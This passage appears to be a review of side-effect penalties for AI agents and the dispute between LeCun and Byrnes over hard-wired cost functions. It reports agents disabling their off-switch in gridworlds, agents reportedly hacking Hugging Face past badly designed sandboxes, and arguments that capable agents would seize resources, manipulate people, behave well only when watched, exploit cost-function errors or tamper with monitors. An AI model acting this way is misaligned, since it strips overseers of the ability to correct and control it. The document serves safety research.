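$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

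Suppose three auxiliary rewards have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 after doing nothing, which sum to 2.0. The corner push changes them to 0, 0 and 0.4, a total change of 1.8, or 0.9 after dividing by that sum. The sideways push changes them to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.3, a total change of 0.1, or 0.05 after the same division. Multiplying by $\lambda = 0.67$, the value used in the main experiments, gives penalties of 0.60 and 0.03.

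The auxiliary rewards in those experiments were random, so none of them described the side effect. Turner and colleagues argue that this works because trapping a box or breaking a machine interferes with many goals at once, probably including the designer's real goal. Five random rewards were enough in their version of the box task, which supports the argument at least for small grids.

### What would have happened otherwise

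The choice of baseline can create new bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tested a robot in a simulated sushi restaurant, using a penalty that compared the current state with the starting state. The robot took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would have been irreversible.

An *inaction* baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted, so the robot isn't penalised when the customer eats. But if the robot's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, the intact vase counts as a continuing side effect, because it would have broken without the robot. The robot therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so the rescue is penalised once and the robot has no reason to undo it.

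Turner and colleagues tested these choices on five small tasks, each with one thing the robot should avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to the belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a worker.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
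| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

AUP penalises gains as well as losses because, in the off-switch task, a robot about to be switched off gains options by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues reply that penalising gains can also prevent useful changes. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tasks if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so the comparison is better evidence for those two choices than for AUP itself.

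The stepwise baseline has its own weakness, which *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates with a robot leaving a house. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing also breaks the vase, so the robot receives no further penalty for leaving the door open. The full inaction baseline would give the robot a reason to close the door, but it also makes the robot put the rescued vase back. Neither baseline distinguishes side effects, which the robot should undo, from the results of its task, which it should leave in place.

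Doing nothing may not be safe. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which the least disruptive action might seem to be letting go of the wheel.

### SafeLife

Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is impossible in a large environment. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test side-effect methods in a harder environment than those with a few dozen states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which an empty cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Disturbing the fragile green patterns nearby doesn't affect its reward, but the side-effect score measures how much they differ from how they would have been without the agent. Some levels also contain cells that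 grow at random, so the agent almost never sees the same state twice.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used AUP with a single auxiliary reward. They trained a network to compress views of the grid into one number, used that number as the auxiliary reward, and learned its values over a million steps. They then trained the agent with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

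| Task | Reward, compared with PPO | Side effects, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns, random growth | 111% | 39% |
| Remove patterns | Similar | About 75% |

A simpler penalty on every difference from the starting grid prevented more side effects in two of the three tasks without random growth, but reduced the agent's reward. With random growth, the penalty usually left it wandering around and earning nothing.

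These results are the best evidence that AUP works beyond toy problems, but they are uneven. In separate runs on the first task, AUP with the same default settings had just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 28%. The tests also used the levels the agents had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Four or eight auxiliary rewards made the results worse, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more rewards had helped in the gridworlds.

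### How large the penalty should be

In the box example, any $\lambda$ between 4 and 172 gives the right behaviour. Below 4, the robot traps the box, and above 172, it scores higher by staying still. Real tasks may have a much narrower range. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode and every auxiliary reward. Finishing therefore gives a reward of $1-\lambda$, so a robot with $\lambda > 1$ never finishes. On SafeLife, raising the final $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values stopped it from moving.

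Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty size from eight values between 0.1 and 300, using a performance score that included the side effects. A designer who could calculate that score wouldn't need the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a large penalty size $\lambda$ and lowering it until the robot does something useful. This is safer than starting with a small one, but it doesn't reveal side effects that appear only in new situations.

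Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust $\lambda$ during use instead. After each action, they observe a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and update

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable average loss and $\eta$ the size of each adjustment. They also replace the auxiliary values $Q_i$ with scores from any set of overseers. If $\bar\lambda$ is large enough to make the system always choose a harmless default action, the average loss after $n$ actions is at most

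$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the bound is 21% after 100 actions and 11.1% after 1,000.

In a gridworld where the risk of harming wildlife changed with the seasons, the agent caused harm on about the same share of steps under a fixed penalty (22.5%) as under an adjusted one (22.9%), but its total reward was 70 with the adjusted penalty and 62 with the fixed one. Overman and Bayati also tested two text adventure games, with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the player and five copies of a smaller model as overseers. With a target of 10%, ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game and reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and reward from 435 to 332.

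The loss in those games came from a model that checked each action against 13 categories of violation, such as stealing and deception. The penalty lists no harms, but its size depends on those categories. The method raises $\lambda$ only after something has gone wrong, and Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

### Whose options the penalty protects

Relative reachability and AUP measure what the robot could do next, so they can miss harm to people. A robot that reads someone's diary aloud, for instance, can still reach nearly every arrangement of the room. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises AUP and related methods on this ground, and proposes putting a limit on harm to the people affected ahead of the robot's own objective.

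Krakovna and colleagues partly answer this in their work on future tasks. They derive their penalty from the idea that people will want the robot to do other things later, so they use the robot's future options as a proxy for people's. If the robot may have to put flowers in a vase, it has a reason not to break the vase now. Rewarding future options alone would encourage the robot to take food from someone who is about to eat it, so the method gives no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic, and that the resulting incentives then match those of relative reachability. The method doesn't solve the diary example, because embarrassing someone doesn't prevent any later task.

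### With a learned dynamics model

The gridworld planners that succeeded had perfect models of their environments. Krakovna and colleagues used such a model to compute the result of doing nothing, and Turner and colleagues' planners used one to look nine steps ahead. A version of AUP without a model failed the off-switch task. It compared disabling the switch immediately with waiting one step, after which the robot could still disable it. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.996, an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on gives a penalty of 1 before scaling, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would give 250.

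A learned dynamics model can predict further ahead, but the penalty then covers only the harm the model predicts. Suppose no recording shows a box in a corner, and the model wrongly predicts that the robot can get it out. If that error lowers the corner penalty in the box example from 7.5 to 2.5, the short route scores 42.5 and beats the long route's 40.5. A long search would tend to find plans that score well because of such errors.

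AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife even though a network had learned the auxiliary values. This is some reassurance, but the agent trained in the real game, so every state it evaluated had occurred. A planner would apply the same network to predicted states, where both the prediction and the value could be wrong.

Inverse reward design has a similar gap when the dynamics model is learned. In Lavaland, the robot received the features of every tile and knew how its moves worked. For a learned planner, lava would be new to the dynamics model as well as to the reward. If the model predicts that the tiles ahead will look like dirt, every candidate reward will score them as dirt, and worst-case planning will not avoid them. The encoder may also discard the features that make lava look unusual. Fang and colleagues found that LeWM's latent states lost much of the information about unfamiliarity.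 Combining inverse reward design with an uncertainty penalty on the dynamics could help because they address different errors, but neither would detect lava that the encoder and every model in the ensemble represent as dirt.

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (2026) trains a reachability estimate on top of a frozen world model and uses it to rank plans by progress towards a goal. A side-effect penalty would need the same kind of estimate, but for every state a plan might put out of reach, including states that the recordings barely cover.

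## The dispute over a hard-wired cost function

The systems described so far each do a single job. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) instead proposes a general-purpose agent that plans with a learned world model and gets its basic goals from a fixed cost function. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and now chairs AMI Labs, a company developing such agents. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to write a cost function that would make a capable agent of this kind safe.

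### The proposed agent

The agent has six modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a state, the world model predicts later states, and the actor proposes actions. The cost module gives each state a single number. A short-term memory stores states with their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

The actor plans by searching for the actions with the lowest total predicted cost, for instance with gradient descent, and replans after executing the first few. In the agent's faster mode, a policy trained to imitate its earlier plans picks actions directly.

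The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s).$$

The first part of the cost function is the *intrinsic cost* (IC), which training cannot change. The second is a trainable critic (TC) that predicts future intrinsic costs. In the simplest version, training the critic reduces the error $\|IC(s_{\tau+\delta}) - TC(s_\tau)\|^2$, where $s_\tau$ is a stored state and $s_{\tau+\delta}$ is a later one.

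LeCun compares the intrinsic costs to the drives of animals. A robot might have costs for physical damage, extreme heat and a low battery. It might also have drives to stand up, explore, seek human company and praise, and avoid causing people pain. He wants the intrinsic costs to be immutable to prevent behavioural collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviour. The worry is reasonable, because if learning could change these costs, the easiest way to lower them might be to redefine them.

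However, only the terms $IC_i$ are immutable. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$, so that the agent can focus on different goals at different times. Suppose plan A has a task cost of 1 and a danger cost of 3, while plan B has a task cost of 4 and no danger cost. If danger has a weight of 2, A costs 7 and B costs 4, so the agent chooses B. If the configurator lowers that weight to 0.5, A costs 2.5 and the agent chooses A, although neither term has changed.

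### From drives to guardrails

In later talks and posts, LeCun has put more emphasis on rules. LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, another winner of the 2018 award, proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, and LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that LeCun wants to hard-wire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that his examples are two broad ones, submission to humans and empathy, and simple rules such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

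The simple rules will have gaps, like any list of forbidden behaviours, so the broad guardrails have to cover the rest. These guardrails are much harder to build, because empathy requires judging how people feel, while a rule against running people over requires predicting where the car and the people will be.

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, showed where the guardrails fit into planning. A task cost $T$ scores the final predicted state, and guardrail costs $G_k$ score the states along the way:

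$$C(a_{1:H}) = T(\hat s_H) + \sum_{t}\sum_k G_k(\hat s_t).$$

The slides describe the guardrails both as costs and as constraints. Enough progress on the task can outweigh a cost but not a constraint. Either way, a guardrail can't prevent a collision that the world model fails to predict.

LeCun presented DINO-WM and LeWM as examples of planning with a world model. Neither system has guardrail terms, so their results do not test the safety proposal. The results do show that hard-wiring a planner to pursue its objective guarantees less than it may seem to. On the Wall task, CEM only minimised its cost, yet it still replaced working plans with adversarial ones.

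### Drives that oppose human control

Byrnes begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, which LeCun lists as possible drives. If the intrinsic cost rises as the battery runs down, and the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, plans to secure a power supply without anyone's permission have a lower predicted cost. Plans to persuade people to recharge it may too. Similarly, an agent with a curiosity drive would benefit from being able to explore without asking.

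This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Removing the three drives would therefore not be enough. Byrnes argues that a goal such as designing a better solar cell would make the same steps useful, and that a capable agent may need curiosity to learn at all. He also rejects the suggestion that people could solve the problem by treating the agent well, because people who lack any concern for others also feel hunger and pain, and kind treatment doesn't give them that concern.

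Experiments support a small part of this argument. In Turner and colleagues' gridworld, an agent without a side-effect penalty disabled its off-switch because being switched off would have reduced its reward. But the designers put the switch within reach, and the agent had an exact model of a tiny world. None of the learned planners tested on Push-T or Wall has a model of people, so those tests can't show whether a planner would manipulate anyone, and that part of the argument concerns future systems.

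In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that an AI system should be able to judge how reliable its predictions are. When it is uncertain what an action will do, it should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. But this form of curiosity, like any bonus for uncertainty, leads the agent to unfamiliar situations, where a frozen cost function is least likely to be right.

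### A frozen classifier and a learning critic

LeCun's paper doesn't specify how to compute a drive such as empathy, so Byrnes guesses at a method:

1. Record video from the robot's cameras while it moves about.
2. Ask people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with people, whether people nearby are joyful, whether the robot has human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
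3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
4. Train a network to predict the score from a frame, then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

The first difficulty is that high ratings don't guarantee a good situation. If the robot strapped people to beds and gave them heroin, they might praise it constantly and appear free of pain. Byrnes offers this as an example of the countless possible errors, not as a prediction.

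He then identifies two generalisation problems. The frozen classifier has to score scenes unlike the ones people labelled, and the critic has to score plans unlike any in its experience. In both cases, the agent's search leads it towards the errors. For example, an agent might discover that films of happy people get a good score, start editing films, and find that certain odd textures raise the score further. An agent able to invent new technology could consider unprecedented plans, and it would favour those whose future cost the critic underestimates.

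Let $h(s)$ be the cost that the designer would give to state $s$, and let $e_1(s)$ be the classifier's error, so that $IC(s) = h(s) + e_1(s)$. The critic learns to predict $IC$ and adds its own error, $e_2$. Training can reduce $e_2$, but even a critic that predicted $IC$ perfectly would reproduce $e_1$.

Suppose a plan leads to a state whose cost should be 5. The frozen classifier gives the state a cost of 1, and the critic predicts −2. After the agent executes the plan, training moves the critic's estimate from −2 towards 1, but nothing moves it towards 5. Freezing the classifier prevents it from drifting, but also prevents training from correcting its mistakes.

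LeCun's design can reduce $e_2$ without carrying out a harmful plan, because the critic can also train on states that the world model simulates. This works only where the world model predicts those states correctly.

Experiments on existing systems support both halves of the mechanism. Tian and colleagues' search found a mosaic that a frozen image classifier labelled a cat, and Sims and colleagues found that errors in a value function can ruin a policy even under exact dynamics. Neither result shows that a large agent would make the particular mistakes Byrnes describes. Better training data might make the errors rarer, while a stronger search might find more of them, and we can't tell from small planners which effect would be larger.

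Byrnes also considers penalising the agent for leaving the training distribution. He sees this as the start of a promising research direction, but expects the obvious versions to cripple the agent's ability to learn and do research. In Ni and colleagues' maze experiments, even a small penalty on uncertainty severely reduced the score, which is a modest form of the same problem.

### Objections from readers

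One reader of Byrnes's post objected that the intrinsic cost receives the world model's latent state, not raw images, so odd textures that fool an image classifier might never reach it. Byrnes agreed that this could make the problem less severe, but pointed out that it makes labelling harder. People can rate a video frame, but they can't read a latent state. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the latent state represents.

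He also asked how an immutable cost could work if the world model keeps learning. The meaning of the latent numbers would change, but the classifier would still process them as before, so familiar scenes could produce inputs unlike those it was trained on. Freezing the encoder would prevent this, but the agent could then not learn to represent anything new.

Another reader proposed learning human feelings from large amounts of video and text instead of a small labelled set. Byrnes replied that a network trained to predict the next frame can't be queried for someone's feelings. A third reader suggested training a small classifier on the features inside such a network. Byrnes accepted this but said his argument already assumed good training practice of that kind. Better features may help a good deal, as DINO-WM's encoder seemed to on the TwoRoom task, but that encoder didn't prevent a drop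 in performance on unfamiliar Push-T episodes.

Another objection was that the heroin example only shows that the objective was badly chosen. The reader suggested predicting how people today would judge a future if they were properly informed and nobody had manipulated them. They would presumably reject the heroin. Byrnes agreed that such changes would improve the proposal, but knew of no version that gives a strong reason to expect safety. The network would still have the first generalisation problem, because it would have to predict people's judgements about futures unlike any they have judged before.

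### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, argued in May 2023 that a modified version of the architecture might be safe. He proposed adding a module, the *altruism controller*, to record how much social and self-interested drives usually contribute to the agent's plans in each context. For example, saving power might dominate the plan for a single arm movement, while people's happiness should dominate the plan for a whole day. If a day's plan depended unusually heavily on self-interested drives, or if the situation was entirely new, the module would trigger a higher-level review or reconfigure the actor.

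This controller could catch an agent that seizes a power supply to keep its battery full, but it is less suited to detecting errors in the social drives themselves. The heroin plan scores well because of praise and apparent joy, so the balance between the drives would look excellent. Only the check for new situations might stop the plan, and that check is another detector of unfamiliar inputs. Leventov acknowledged that the controller could fail or the agent could tamper with it.

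He also suggested that the critic should judge whether plans meet human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. Byrnes answered that he would not know what code to write for this, even if only one person's opinion counted. Leventov himself thought the design would require much new science and a very large research project.

Leventov responded in the comments to the conflict between a fixed cost function and a changing world model, arguing that immutability is a matter of degree. Developers could slow the world model's learning enough for the cost function, the tools for inspecting the agent and people's understanding of it to keep up. He thought the model's high-level concepts might have to stay almost unchanged over any five-year period. This would remove much of the conflict, but it would also sacrifice what LeCun most wants from the architecture: fast adaptation to new situations,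 which is largely how he defines intelligence.

### Correcting safeguards along the way

LeCun's 2022 paper describes a vision, and every module in it needs years of work, so it may seem unfair to demand a finished cost function now. On this view, engineers will find and correct faults in the safeguards as they build the system. LeCun's recent statements are in line with this view. According to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said in Seoul in October 2026 that developing AI is safer than building jets if suitable safety standards are in place. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system able to dominate humanity can't appear suddenly.

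In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the barriers meant to contain the agents. He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do. His explanation is compatible with Byrnes's argument, since a planner that exploits an error in its cost function is also following exactly what its designers wrote. But those agents used language models, not LeCun's architecture, so the incident is weak evidence about hard-wired costs.

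Byrnes objects to leaving the cost function until last. If researchers solve everything else first, they will know how to build capable agents that are indifferent to people, but not how to build safe ones. He compares this to engineering a new intelligent species before working out whether it will care about humans. He considers the existence of kind people a decent but inconclusive argument that a suitable cost function is possible, because kindness may also depend on growing up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

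Correcting failures as they appear works well when they are visible, their causes are traceable and the damage is small. The Wall planner's failures met all these conditions, and correcting the recorded positions removed most of its adversarial plans. KataGo's developers could see the program's failures too, but new attackers kept beating the defended versions. LeCun's comparison with jets is convincing if advanced agents' mistakes turn out to be more like the Wall planner's, and if people can still stop an agent after it makes one. Experiments with a planner that pushes blocks cannot settle whether both will be true.

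### Rewards that read thoughts

Byrnes has since widened his argument beyond LeCun's design. In December 2025, he called for a research field devoted to reward function design. He complained that a typical reinforcement learning textbook has a few paragraphs on choosing the reward and about 300 pages on maximising it.

Byrnes distinguishes rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and its results, which he calls behaviourist, from rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. A penalty for stealing is behaviourist if it applies only when someone detects the theft, and it then has the same effect on the learning algorithm as a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable agent trained this way to behave well when it is observed and look for chances to misbehave when it is not.

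He thinks human social instincts avoid this because thoughts alone can trigger them. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, even if they see and hear nothing. His simplest example is a fear of spiders. If the brain punished only the sight of a spider, closing one's eyes would prevent the punishment, and the learning system would soon learn to do that. The fear is more useful if it also responds to the belief that a spider is near.

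Byrnes suggests a mechanism for this. A detector learns to recognise the presence of another person, but only when there is direct evidence, such as a face or a voice. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still runs and responds when thoughts about an absent person resemble what it has learned. The brain therefore never learns that harming absent people carries no penalty.

LeCun's intrinsic cost scores states that the world model predicts, so it is not purely behaviourist. If a latent state represents a theft that nobody will notice, a cost term could in principle penalise it. But if people labelled only the thefts they could see, a classifier trained on those labels may have learned to recognise only visible theft. A detector that classifies thoughts is also a trained network, so a planner's search could find thoughts that the detector misjudges. Byrnes offers these ideas as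 tools for thinking about the problem, not as a finished design.

Byrnes also asks how long the critic should keep learning from the reward. Long training makes the critic predict the reward accurately, so it also reproduces the reward's loopholes ($e_1$ above). If training is short, the critic may miss some of these loopholes, but it keeps more of its own errors ($e_2$) and depends more on the order of its experiences. Byrnes has no general answer, but he suggests stopping updates only in chosen situations, as the detector of other people does.

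### Whether any single number can hold

A more sweeping objection is that any single number will fail once a search optimises it strongly enough. This applies to LeCun's cost module, which adds everything into one number, and to a reward based on reading thoughts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem supports the objection under its assumptions, but only for rewards that ignore something people value. Kwa and colleagues showed that errors need not ruin a search if they are independent and have light enough tails. The objection therefore gives reason to expect trouble from incomplete rewards, but does not prove that every reward must fail.

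Changing what the planner's score measures may help. Byrnes has sketched a planner that scores each plan on how well it achieves its goal and how well the whole course of action fits the idea that humans stay in control. A plan that takes control away from people and returns it later could score well if only the final state counted, but it would fail the second criterion. LeCun's guardrails can make the same distinction because they score every predicted state. Both approaches depend on a network that recognises human control in unfamiliar plans, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build one.

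Humans are the main evidence that a fixed set of drives can produce kindness. Byrnes guesses that the human equivalent of the intrinsic cost would fill hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, though nobody knows what those lines are. But people search through far fewer plans than a powerful machine might, and can't easily rebuild the world to suit their drives. When a reader asked what would happen if human intelligence were radically enhanced, Byrnes said he wasn't sure.
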